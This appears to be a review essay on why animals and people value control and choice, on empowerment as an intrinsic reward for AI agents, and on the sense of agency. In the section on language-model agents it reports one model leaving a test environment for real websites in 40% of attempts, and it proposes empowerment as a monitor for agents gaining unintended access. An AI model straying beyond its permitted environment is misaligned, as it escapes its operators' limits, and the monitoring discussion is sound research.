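# The preference for control and choice in animals and humans, compared with empowerment in artificial agents

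## Control, choice and what it means to value them for their own sake

The psychologists Voss and Homzie found that rats in a maze tend to prefer a route that opens onto a choice of paths over a route with only one path, even though all the paths lead to the same food. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) lists similar preferences for two options over one in pigeons and monkeys.

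People and animals often act as if influence over events were worth having in itself. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this behaviour for decades, and researchers in artificial intelligence have built agents that seek something similar. The subject is difficult because control and choice are usually useful. An animal that can affect what happens to it eats better and suffers less harm, so it would seek control even if it cared only about food and safety. Evidence that a person or animal values control for its own sake has to come from situations in which these benefits are absent, or are the same with and without control, and such situations take some care to construct.

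### Contingency

Control rests on a difference between two probabilities. Suppose a cage has a lever and a feeder. In a minute when the rat leaves the lever alone, food arrives with probability 0.2. In a minute when the rat presses, food arrives with probability 0.8. The contingency between pressing and food, which psychologists write ΔP, is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6,

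where the vertical bar means "given". Now the experimenter resets the feeder so that food arrives with probability 0.5 whether the rat presses or not. ΔP is then 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Food still follows half of the rat's presses, but pressing makes no difference.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) argue in *From helplessness to controllability* that an animal cannot tell causing an outcome from merely coinciding with it unless it registers what happens both when it acts and when it does not. An animal that tracked only how often food follows a press, a probability they call contiguity, could not make this distinction.

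ΔP can also be negative. If food comes with probability 0.2 after a press and 0.8 without one, ΔP is −0.6. The rat has as much influence as it had with the original lever, but now it gets more food by not pressing. An individual therefore has control over an outcome whenever some available act changes the outcome's probability, even if the outcome is unwelcome. Englund and Cronin define control more narrowly, as the ability to produce desired results predictably. That definition suits work on animal welfare, but it would rule out by definition the possibility that an individual enjoys producing effects it has no other use for.

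Perceived control is the belief that one's acts affect outcomes, and people can overestimate or underestimate how much they do. Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, argue that this belief arises from the opportunity to choose, the actual contingency of outcomes on acts, and the rate of success. If they are right about the rate of success, experiments on control are harder to interpret, because a run of good luck could make people feel in control of events they do not influence.

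### Control without choice, and choice without control

Choice means selecting from more than one alternative. Individuals often exercise control by choosing, but control and choice can each occur without the other. Many writers nevertheless treat the two words as near-synonyms.

Baratta and colleagues describe rats that receive shocks to the tail and can end each shock by turning a small wheel. Turning the wheel is the only act that works. These rats have control over the length of the shock, and they have no menu. (Strictly, a rat can also sit still, and any contingency presupposes that bare alternative. But the rat has no other effective option to weigh against the wheel.)

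*Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control* (Mistry and Liljeholm, 2016) illustrates the opposite case. Its experiments used an imaginary casino where players enter rooms with two slot machines that pay out coloured tokens. In some rooms, both machines give the three colours with the same probabilities, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Players there choose freely on every turn, but their choice doesn't affect how likely each colour is. In other rooms, one machine gives them with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other with probabilities 0, 0.3 and 0.7, so players can decide which colour is likely.

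Mistry and Liljeholm measure this difference with what they call instrumental divergence, which extends the idea of contingency to several acts and several outcomes. It compares each machine's colour probabilities with the average for the two machines, which here is 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Each machine gives its most likely colour with probability 0.7, twice the average. A doubling counts as one bit, and weighting it by that probability gives the room a divergence of 0.7 bits. In a room with identical machines, the divergence is zero.

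Experimenters sometimes offer people an empty choice of this kind. *Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* reports a video-game experiment in which one condition let players pick a blaster, but the pick gave them no control over how much effort the game would demand. If players like such a condition, they like either choosing or a feeling of control. This isn't evidence that they value actual control over effort, because they had none.

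### Useful, wanted, and favoured by evolution

"Control is valuable" can mean several things, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

Saying that control is valuable can mean that it is useful to the individual who has it. Hardly anyone disputes that control has this instrumental value. Mistry and Liljeholm give the example of two actions, one of which brings food and the other water. After a large meal without a drink you want water, and a few hours later you may want food again. Because the actions bring different things, you can choose the one that meets your current need, which you could not do if both brought the same thing.

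Valuing control intrinsically can also mean wanting it for itself, apart from any further result. This concerns what motivates the animal or person now, and the usefulness of control does not establish it. A rat could seek control only because control has brought it food, and lose all interest once the food no longer depended on control.

Finally, it can be the historical claim that natural selection favoured animals that wanted control. Englund and Cronin report an argument of this kind by Leotti and colleagues, who hold that the desire to choose has become a biological imperative because control improves an animal's chance of survival.

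Animals can want control for its own sake even if that desire evolved because control helped them survive. The reason a desire evolved is different from what the desire is for. A taste for sweet things, for example, presumably spread because sugar supplies energy, yet a person who enjoys a diet drink wants the sweetness and gets almost no energy from it. Similarly, an animal might want control in a situation where control brings it nothing, because control helped its ancestors often enough. With such a desire, the animal would not have to calculate each time whether control is going to be useful.

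The evolutionary argument makes an intrinsic desire for control plausible, but experiments have to show whether it exists. Evolution could also have produced animals that are good at learning when control is useful but do not want control for its own sake.

### White's effectance motivation

The Harvard psychologist Robert White gave the first full statement of the view that individuals want control for its own sake. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), in a history of theories of motivation, trace the idea back to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 of behaviour connected simply to the "pleasure of being a cause". But the theories that dominated the next decades largely left it out. Clark Hull explained motivation as the reduction of uncomfortable tensions such as hunger and thirst, and psychoanalysts attributed it to sex and aggression. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) proposed a separate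 drive to have effects on one's surroundings, which he called effectance motivation.

Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) went back to White's texts to establish what he meant. His typical cases were the exploratory movement and object play of the young. The satisfaction, which he called a feeling of efficacy, comes from noticing that one's action had a consequence. The consequence need not be intended, since someone who is exploring cannot foresee the results, and it need not be difficult to produce. White did require some novelty. Interest lasts while actions keep producing variations on what is familiar, and it fades once a situation "no longer presents new possibilities".

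White's concept of effectance is narrower than what later psychologists measured. Deterding and colleagues find that competence researchers, who name White as the founder of their field, conflate effectance with performing well at a task and with improving one's skills. Their standard questionnaires contain items such as "I think I am pretty good at this activity". A person could agree with that about a dull routine, and an infant delighted by a rattle has no task to be good at. Studies of felt competence are therefore only indirect evidence about White's claim.

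If effectance fades as a situation becomes familiar, this fading can't distinguish it from curiosity, which fades too. Both accounts predict that a child will tire of a toy.

### What else could explain the preference

If an animal or a person prefers the option that offers a choice, the experiment must rule out at least six other explanations before researchers can attribute the preference to the intrinsic value of choice.

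- The free side may pay better. If one option pays nine times in ten and another once in ten, someone who knows this and can choose earns 0.9 per trial, while someone who receives one of the two at random earns 0.5. The forced option therefore has to match the best of the free options. The levers described earlier would fail as a test for a similar reason: a rat that always presses gets food with probability 0.8 at the lever that works and 0.5 at the one that does not. A fairer rival to the working lever would be a feeder that delivers at 0.8 whatever the rat does.

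- Choosing may bring information. Catania and Sagvolden (1980), in *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, dealt with this by careful arrangement of lit keys. The free side had three green keys and one red, and the forced side had one green and three red. Green keys led to food and red keys did not. Both displays thus had four keys, two colours and one odd key out, which made them equal in number, variety and information. They differed in how many keys were worth pecking.

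- Variety may be the attraction. In the imaginary casino, a room with two different machines yields three colours of token and a room with identical machines yields two. Mistry and Liljeholm therefore ran a second experiment in which a computer sometimes played, alternating between the machines. Under the computer the variety remains and the choice disappears, so anyone who simply likes variety should still prefer the mixed room.

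- A subject may be keeping options for later. This is ordinary prudence, and it can slip into an experiment unnoticed. In the casino, the worth of the tokens changed from time to time, always after players had committed themselves to a room. In some blocks one kind of machine was worth $2.30 a play on average and the other $1.60. Mistry and Liljeholm count the mixed room at the average of the two, $1.95, but a player who stays with the better machine earns $2.30 there, and can switch if the values change. A preference for that room might well be insurance.

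- The subject may have learned to associate choice with reward. Through most of life, having a choice goes together with getting more of what one wants, and signs of choice could acquire value in the way that the sound of a food packet does for a cat. Equal payoffs within one experiment do not erase such a history. A learned value of this kind ought to fade over enough trials in which choice brings nothing extra, but nobody can say in advance how many trials are enough.

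- Choosing may change how much people like what they chose. *Choice enhances touch pleasantness* recounts the classic finding by the psychologist Jack Brehm: people reported liking an option more after they had picked it than before. The free side would then gain from a revaluation of its contents, and a desire for control need not come into it.

Unlike the other items on the list, keeping options open involves wanting control, but only as a means to something else. Experimenters therefore still have to rule it out.

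### Two experimental designs

The yoked design tests how control affects an individual when events are otherwise the same. Seligman and Maier introduced a version with three groups of dogs in the 1960s. Dogs in the first group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was paired with one in the first and received the same shocks at the same times, so its shocks ended when its partner pressed the panel. The third group received no shocks. Because the two shocked groups went through physically identical events, Baratta and colleagues attribute any later difference between them to control. Comparing them with the third group shows whether the shocks had any effect.

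That inference assumes that shocks of equal length and strength have equal effects, which they may not. If a shock hurts more at some moments than at others, a dog with a panel may cut short the worst ones, while its partner's shocks end regardless of how much they hurt. Testing more pairs of dogs would not fix this, because the advantage always goes to the dog with the panel. Yoking also doesn't let the animal choose whether to have control, so on its own it cannot show that the animal wants control.

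The two-stage design supplies that opportunity. Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) used it with people in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*. On each trial, the subject first picks one of two symbols. One leads to a free choice between two abstract pictures, and the other to a forced choice, where the subject must take a picture selected by the computer, always the same one. Subjects are paid only after the second stage. They learn how often each picture pays in a training phase with equal numbers of free and forced trials. In one block of trials, all three pictures pay with probability 0.5. In another, the forced picture and one of the free pictures always pay, while the other free picture never does. Choosing freely in that block cannot raise a subject's earnings, and picking the wrong picture lowers them. Revaluation is also an unlikely explanation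 for a preference for free choice in that block, because people revalue mainly after choosing between options they like about equally.

The share of trials on which subjects pick the free symbol measures their preference. To measure how much reward they will give up for a choice, the experimenter raises the chance of reward on the forced side until they pick both sides equally often. A subject who splits evenly between a free side with at best a 0.75 chance of reward and a forced side with a 0.85 chance gives up a 0.10 chance of reward for the choice. Researchers call this extra value the free-choice premium.

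Subjects place extra value on choosing, and how this relates to control depends on what the choice changes. In a forced trial, the subject still acts and still receives money for it. In the block where every picture pays 0.5, the free side adds a choice that has no effect on the money.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Psychologists also fit its equations to the behaviour of animals and people. It makes it possible to define "for its own sake" more exactly.

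A state is the situation the agent is in, such as standing at a fork in a maze. An action is something the agent can do there. A reward is a number it receives as a result, such as 1 for food and 0 for no food. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less.

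Value in this sense already includes everything instrumental. If a fork in the maze led to more food, the fork would have a high value for an agent whose only reward was food. To give an agent an intrinsic preference, its designer changes the reward itself by adding an intrinsic-reward bonus, a reward for some property of the agent's own experience or situation. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, can serve as such a bonus. In the two-stage experiment, a bonus for having a choice would enter like this:

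value of the free side = max(Q₁, Q₂) + b

value of the forced side = Q₃

Each Q is the expected reward from one picture, and b is the bonus. When the forced picture has the same expected reward as the better free picture, Q₃ equals max(Q₁, Q₂), so a subject who knows the expected rewards and still prefers the free side must have a positive b. A positive b measures the preference but doesn't explain it, because a lifetime of learning to associate choice with reward could also produce one.

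Subjects who do not know the payoffs exactly can prefer the free side even without a bonus. Munuera and colleagues point to a bias in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and values a state at the highest of these estimates. Suppose all three pictures pay half the time, and the agent has tried each of them twice. Its estimate for any one picture is 0, 0.5 or 1, and averages 0.5. But the higher of two such estimates averages about 0.69, so the free side looks better than the forced side because the agent takes the maximum of two noisy numbers. After 24 tries of each picture, the gap shrinks to about 0.06. If one free picture always pays and the other never does, the estimates are exact after one try of each, and the gap is zero. A subject who still prefers the free side in that case must have some other reason.

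## Empowerment as a measure of control

A designer who wants to reward an agent for having control needs a measure of how much control each situation offers. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed one that requires no description of the agent's task. They argued that a bacterium near sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money all have more options than others of their kind, and they looked for a single quantity that would capture this.

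### The definition

The proposal treats the world as a telephone line on which the agent sends messages to itself. The agent performs some actions and later reads its sensors. If the reading reveals a lot about which actions it performed, it has a lot of influence over what it senses. If the reading would have been the same whatever it did, it has none. Empowerment is

E = max I(A; S′), with the maximum over all p(A).

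A is a sequence of n actions, which the agent fixes in advance, and S′ is the sensor reading after the last of them. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits by which knowing the sensor reading reduces uncertainty about the actions, on average. (One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) It depends on p(A), the probability with which the agent performs each sequence. An agent that always did the same thing would transmit no information, however responsive the world around it. Empowerment is therefore defined as the largest value of I(A; S′) over all possible choices of p(A), which information theorists call the capacity of a channel. This makes it a measure of what the agent could do from its present situation, regardless of what it actually does.

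In a simple example, an agent on a square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and it senses which cell it is in. Nothing is random. Away from the walls, its five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, just as staying put does. The five actions then lead to only three cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

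Taking the maximum changes the result in the corner. Three of the agent's five actions leave it where it is, so picking all five equally often would give mutual information of 1.37 bits. The agent reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits by picking those three actions less often, so that it ends up in each of the three reachable cells equally often. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv) shows that an agent in the open can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. The 25 possible sequences of two actions therefore lead to only 13 cells, which gives 3.70 bits.

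Noise lowers empowerment even when the number of possible outcomes stays the same. Suppose there are two buttons and two lights, and each button always turns on its own light. Empowerment is 1 bit. Now suppose faulty wiring swaps the result 10% of the time. An agent that presses both buttons equally often sees each light half the time, which makes 1 bit of uncertainty about the light. Knowing the button leaves

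0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits

of that uncertainty, so the button accounts for the other 0.53. If the wiring swaps the result 50% of the time, the button accounts for nothing and empowerment is 0.

These figures agree with the idea of contingency. The difference between a light's probability given one button and its probability given the other is 1, 0.8 and 0 in the three cases. With a 90% swap the difference would be −0.8, and empowerment would again be 0.53 bits, because an agent that knew the wiring could use the buttons just as well. One-step empowerment is zero exactly when no action changes the probability of any sensor reading. In the imaginary casino, the room with two different machines has an empowerment of 0.7 bits, the same as its instrumental divergence, because instrumental divergence weights the machines equally and equal weights happen to be best for these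 mirror-image machines.

The definition of empowerment does not include the agent's beliefs. A gambler who thinks the way he throws the dice affects how they land has perceived control over them but no empowerment.

### From a measure to a reward

Empowerment assigns a number to every state, so a designer can pay it out as an intrinsic-reward bonus:

reward on reaching state s = task reward + β × E(s)

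where β sets how much the bonus counts. Many experiments leave out the task reward altogether, so that the agent acts on empowerment alone. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used the simplest scheme: the agent works out, for each available action, how much empowerment it can expect in the next state, and takes the action with the highest figure.

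The probabilities that achieve the maximum are part of a calculation of what the agent could do. They do not describe what it actually does, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. In a large room the agent can reach the most cells from the middle, so it goes there and may then stay. The agent receives the bonus for having influence, whether or not it uses that influence. White's feeling of efficacy, by contrast, came from noticing a consequence of something one had done.

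### Why exact values are out of reach, and how to estimate them

The standard method for computing a channel's capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, has to enumerate every action sequence and every outcome. With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are almost ten million sequences. A sensor that produces black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible readings, a number with 121 digits. The algorithm also requires the probability of each outcome given each sequence, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know.

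Mohamed and Rezende got round this by training a neural network to work backwards. The network receives the state before and the state after, and it assigns a probability to each action sequence that might have led from one to the other. The better it predicts, the more information the outcome must carry about the actions. Formally,

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + average of log q(A | S′)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the actions beforehand and q is the network's prediction. (The starting state, left out of the formula, is fixed.) An imperfect network can only make the right-hand side too small. With the faulty buttons, a network that puts 90% on the button matching the light yields the true 0.53 bits. An overconfident one that puts 99% on it yields 0.32, and one that always answers fifty-fifty yields 0.

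Alternately training the network and adjusting the action probabilities raises the bound towards empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende compared these estimates with exact values in small environments of at most 400 states, where exact calculation was still possible. They found that the estimates and the exact values were highest in the same places, and in one two-room world the estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in the exact values.

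Their method kept the original assumption that the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) showed that this assumption can badly underestimate an agent's control. In one of its grid worlds, only two of the moves are safe in each cell, the safe moves differ between neighbouring cells, and moves sometimes fail. An agent that observes its position can move around safely, but one that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of where it is and falls into a trap. Empowerment over fixed sequences is therefore lowest in the open square, where an agent that observes its position has the most freedom, and an agent that maximised this measure would stay in a corridor.

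Gregor and colleagues replaced fixed action sequences with skills, which are policies that respond to events and eventually stop. The agent carries out a randomly chosen skill, and a network predicts from the final state which skill it was. The agent's reward is high when the prediction is right. With 30 equally likely skills, the maximum reward is log₂ 30 = 4.9 bits, which the agent can reach only if every skill ends in a recognisably different state. In a noisy four-room grid of 25 by 25 cells, agents with fixed sequences could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states, compared with 45.9 for agents with responsive skills.

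Researchers have since developed this into a family of skill-discovery methods. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that one well-known method, DIAYN, makes skills recognisable from all the states the agent passes through, not only the last. Learning many skills from one starting point differs from seeking out states that offer many skills. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the effective empowerment of a particular set of skills, which is the information those skills carry to later states, from potential empowerment, which is the maximum over all possible sets. The paper's agent learns skills, uses them to estimate each state's potential empowerment, and trains a second policy to go where the estimate is high. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) aims to make a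 similar estimate from recorded experience.

### What the agents do

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes a pole-balancing task without the usual reward for keeping the pole upright. The agent chose whatever action led to the most empowerment, and it balanced the pole from a wide range of starting positions. Failure in such a task ends the agent's influence, so it counts as zero empowerment, and states further from failure have more. The paper also reports three-step empowerment in a simulated taxi world, where it ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. Although the program was given no goal of delivering passengers, empowerment rose around a waiting passenger and, with the passenger aboard, around the destination, because these are the places where picking up or dropping off has an effect.

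In some worlds, an agent can raise its empowerment by rebuilding its surroundings. Mohamed and Rezende put an agent that could lay bricks in a maze that slowly filled with lava. Touching the lava reset the agent. The agent maximised its empowerment looking five steps ahead, and it walled off the entrance to a corridor, which kept the lava out. Salge and colleagues put agents in a three-dimensional world of movable blocks and found that agents with different abilities produced recognisably different structures.

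Ji and colleagues have taken this furthest, in Crafter, a survival game like Minecraft with 22 achievements such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. After a billion training steps without any reward from the game, their agents unlocked seven or eight achievements per run. The best earlier agents driven only by intrinsic rewards for exploration unlocked about 5.5. The agents trained by Ji and colleagues gathered materials, made tools, fought off zombies, and early in training built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. In the same study, agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

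I̶t would be easy to read too much into the gathering.

Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over the agent's inventory alone, so collecting things is close to what the reward specifies. Survival and shelter are more informative because the reward includes neither. They emerge because a dead agent can no longer change its inventory.

### Control against novelty and learning

Empowerment is one of several intrinsic rewards that researchers give to agents. A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely met, and an information-gain bonus rewards it for improving its model of the world. All three can lead an agent to the same places, since an unexplored room often contains many things to manipulate.

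Empowerment can favor a different choice from novelty and information gain. Imagine an agent that must choose between two rooms, knowing that the door will lock behind it. One room has buttons that reliably control lights, which the agent has already tried thousands of times. The other has a screen playing a film the agent has never seen and cannot affect. The agent senses only the lights in the first room and only the screen in the second. An agent that maximizes novelty or information gain would choose the film, because it is new and has a plot to learn. An agent that maximizes empowerment would choose the buttons, because they provide 1 bit of empowerment and the film provides 0.

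After enough viewings, the film is no longer novel and the agent can learn nothing more from it, but the buttons still provide 1 bit of empowerment however often the agent presses them. Salge and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent still has a reason to act when there is nothing new to learn. White's effectance fades with familiarity, whereas an agent with only an empowerment bonus would never lose its incentive to shake a rattle.

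In practice, rewarding an agent for its estimated empowerment can discourage exploration. When the agent reaches a new place, the network that infers its skill has not been trained on that place and is probably wrong, so the agent receives little reward for going there. Gregor and colleagues encountered this problem. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022), a comparison of later methods, describes it as a natural result of the empowerment principle, because an agent is rewarded only for influence it can recognise.

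### What the number leaves out

Empowerment does not depend on whether outcomes are good. Suppose a rat in a cage must press one of two levers, one of which shocks its left foot and the other its right. The rat has 1 bit of empowerment. In a second cage, food arrives regularly whatever the rat does, so the rat has zero empowerment. An agent that only maximised empowerment would choose the cage with the shocks. Klyubin and colleagues accept this, noting that an agent that can produce a flash in the dark gains empowerment from it whether or not the flash is useful.

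An agent with many distinct skills may still lack the best one for a given purpose. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) cites a proof that skill discovery based on mutual information does not learn an optimal skill for every possible reward.

Empowerment also depends on the horizon. In a building with two rooms, an agent in a doorway has only three one-step outcomes, fewer than in the middle of a room. Over five steps, it can reach either room from the doorway, and Mohamed and Rezende found the highest empowerment near the doors. Whoever sets the horizon therefore influences where the agent goes, and the theory doesn't specify the right value.

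The definition of empowerment does not specify what the agent's sensors should register. Klyubin and colleagues placed a pushable box on an open grid. When the agent sensed both its own position and the box's, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it. When it sensed only its own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. Ji and colleagues found that the choice of sensed variables also affected behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot with a ball. When empowerment was calculated from every variable, including the robot's own joints, the robot walked to the middle of the arena. When it was calculated from only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball.

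Jung and colleagues explain that in a continuous world without noise, every action has a slightly different result, so every state has maximal empowerment. They had to add noise to get useful values. Klyubin and colleagues called their measure universal, and its formula is the same for every agent, but its values depend on choices about sensors, precision and horizon. A designer can make an agent look strongly or weakly empowered by changing these choices.

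### Language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, applied the idea to programs in which a large language model reads a description of its situation and responds with an action, such as clicking on a link. Their method, EELMA, converts the text into numerical form and estimates how much knowing the agent's action, in addition to its present observation, improves the prediction of a later observation. The result is effective empowerment, averaged over the states the agent visits. It involves no maximization, so it measures the influence of the model's actual choices.

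Two text games, a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, were small enough for empowerment to be calculated directly. The estimates ranked states much as the directly calculated values did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Models with more empowerment also tended to earn more reward. When the experimenters removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

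The results on realistic tasks are more mixed. On WebArena, a set of imitation websites, empowerment correlated strongly with reward in three of the four domains but not at all in online shopping, where success depended on reasoning about prices. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, did poorly on the imitation Reddit but scored high on empowerment because in 40% of its attempts it went to real websites outside the test. In a simulated airline's customer service, empowerment ranked three sizes of Qwen model correctly, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six. In a simulated shop, the ranking was reversed because the smaller models invented invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages, which counted as influence.

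Empowerment did better than simple measures of variety. Across the customer-service tasks, the more capable models used fewer distinct commands, so the variety of states visited correlated negatively with reward (−0.71), while empowerment correlated positively (0.71). Empowerment measures how well an agent can steer towards different outcomes, not just how many it produces. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents.

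In another experiment from the same paper, agents had to find a username and password hidden on a website to reach the administrator's panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.154 bits, against −0.112 for an invalid one. (True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign comes from the approximation.) The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, which makes sense because a username alone doesn't give access to the panel.

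Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect when an agent gains more access than its operators intended. This use doesn't require the agent to want access for its own sake. The experiment gives no evidence that the agents did, since their tasks required logging in and nobody rewarded them for empowerment.

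## How people recognise effects as their own

White's feeling of efficacy, unlike empowerment, depends on noticing the effects of one's own actions. To notice them, a person must be able to tell them apart from other events. Psychologists call the experience of causing an event by one's own action the sense of agency.

### The comparator model

Most people cannot tickle themselves, and the usual explanation is also a theory of how people recognise their own effects. Suppose you draw a finger across the sole of your foot. Motor areas of your brain send a command to the muscles of your arm and hand, and a copy of that command, the efference copy, to other brain areas. The brain uses the copy to predict how the hand will move, what the foot will feel, and when. It compares this prediction with the signals from the foot. If the mismatch is small, you experience the stroke as your own doing and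 the sensation is weak. When a friend strokes your foot, your brain has sent no command and so has no copy from which to predict the touch. The mismatch is therefore large, and the stroke tickles. Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, call this theory the comparator model.

*Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* describes an experiment with a tickling machine by the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues. People worked the machine themselves, had their hand carried along passively, or left the tickling to someone else. The tickle felt weakest when they worked the machine, stronger when their hand was carried along, and strongest when another person did the tickling. The passive result is hard to explain with the simplest version of the model, because a hand that somebody else moves has received no command, so there is no efference copy to weaken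 the tickle. The brain apparently also uses the felt position of the moving hand.

The prediction also covers timing. *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch* reports that people quickly learn to expect a delay between their movement and the touch it produces, and quickly unlearn it. In the study, 30 volunteers moved one robot with the right hand while a second robot stroked their left arm, either at once or 150 ms later.

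People cannot always tell from a match between prediction and outcome whether they caused the outcome. If two people press the same lift button at the same moment, both correctly predict that it will light up. Each has to decide who called the lift from what they know about the situation, and the comparator model does not include that knowledge. Moore and Obhi describe an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley in which people felt more control over a movement they had not made if they had just encountered words that fitted its outcome. These people had sent no command for the movement, so the feeling must have come from an inference about what probably caused it.

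People also seem more likely to recognise an effect as their own when the action was easy to select. *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect* (Ulloa, Vastano and colleagues) describes a task in which people lift a finger on cue while watching a picture of a hand that lifts either the same finger or a different one. Earlier studies with this task found a stronger implicit sign of agency when the fingers matched, even though the person made the same movement. *Action choice and outcome congruency independently affect intentional binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018) accordingly treats the sense of agency as a weighted mix of cues from before and after the movement.

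### Intentional binding

The implicit sign is a distortion of perceived time. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, asked nine people to watch a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds. In some blocks of trials, people pressed a key whenever they liked and reported where the hand had been when they pressed. In others, they heard a tone and reported where the hand had been when it came. The experimenters then made each press produce a tone 250 ms later, and asked people to report the time of either the press or the tone.

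For comparison, they used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to make the hand twitch involuntarily 250 ms before the tone. In a sham condition, the magnet clicked over another part of the brain and no muscle moved. The table shows how far the perceived time of each event shifted compared with when people judged that event alone. The last column is the difference between the two shifts.

| Event 250 ms before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Change in perceived interval |
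|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms shorter |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 58 ms longer |
| Click of the sham pulse | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms shorter |

Haggard and colleagues used the term "intentional binding" for the attraction between the perceived times of a voluntary act and its effect. They proposed that a specific mechanism in the brain causes this binding and helps to produce the experience of agency.

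A second experiment, with twelve new people, varied the delay before the tone. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, people heard the tone 97 ms early with a 250 ms delay, 35 ms early with a 450 ms delay and 11 ms early with a 650 ms delay. When the delays came in random order, the shift was only 32 ms at 250 ms and disappeared at the longer delays. Binding therefore depends on how soon the effect comes and how well people can predict it. The figures are rough, since a constant delay of 250 ms gave a shift of 46 ms in the first experiment and 97 ms in the second.

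### Intention, causation or prediction?

Many researchers have since used binding to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. Whether this is a good measure depends on what causes binding. A twitch produced by a magnet is unintended, unlike a key press, but it is also surprising, and people may be less inclined to regard it as the cause of a tone.

Moore and Obhi report several results that favour a role for intention and motor prediction. When Haggard and Clark used a magnetic pulse to interrupt an intended press and produce an identical involuntary movement instead, binding weakened. Engbert and Wohlschläger made a tone follow 80% of presses in one condition and 20% in another. People perceived their presses as later in the 80% condition, even on trials without a tone, but not when a device moved their finger. Prediction cannot be the whole explanation, though, because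 an event after a press can also change when people think they pressed. Moore and Haggard found that when a tone followed half of the presses, people perceived a press as later if the tone came than if it did not.

Other experiments suggest that binding depends on causation. Buehner and Humphreys (2009) found no binding between intentional actions and events that those actions did not cause. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* later reported binding between a mechanical cause and its effect, without anyone's intentional action. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to compare what happened when people pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it go down by itself. People judged the time between press and tone to be about equally short in the first two situations, which indicates similar binding,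 but they reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce that result. In three experiments with 26 people each, estimates were shorter when people pressed the button than when they watched a hand press it, by 64, 36 and 32 ms. The third experiment followed the original procedure closely and replayed each person's own recorded hand movements. The data did not support Wiesing and Zimmermann's initial suspicion that people in the original study drifted towards a middle estimate, which would hide a difference. They now think less precise hand tracking may explain the different results.

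They conclude that intention causes binding, but their design cannot establish this, because people who press a button, unlike those who watch a virtual hand, both intend the action and move their own hand. Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, separated the two factors by comparing voluntary movements, passive movements and external events that were all similarly predictable. Interval estimates were no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones, but were shorter after both than after external events. The two studies are compatible if a predictable movement of one's own hand is enough for binding. Haggard's involuntary twitches would then have failed to produce binding because they were unpredictable.

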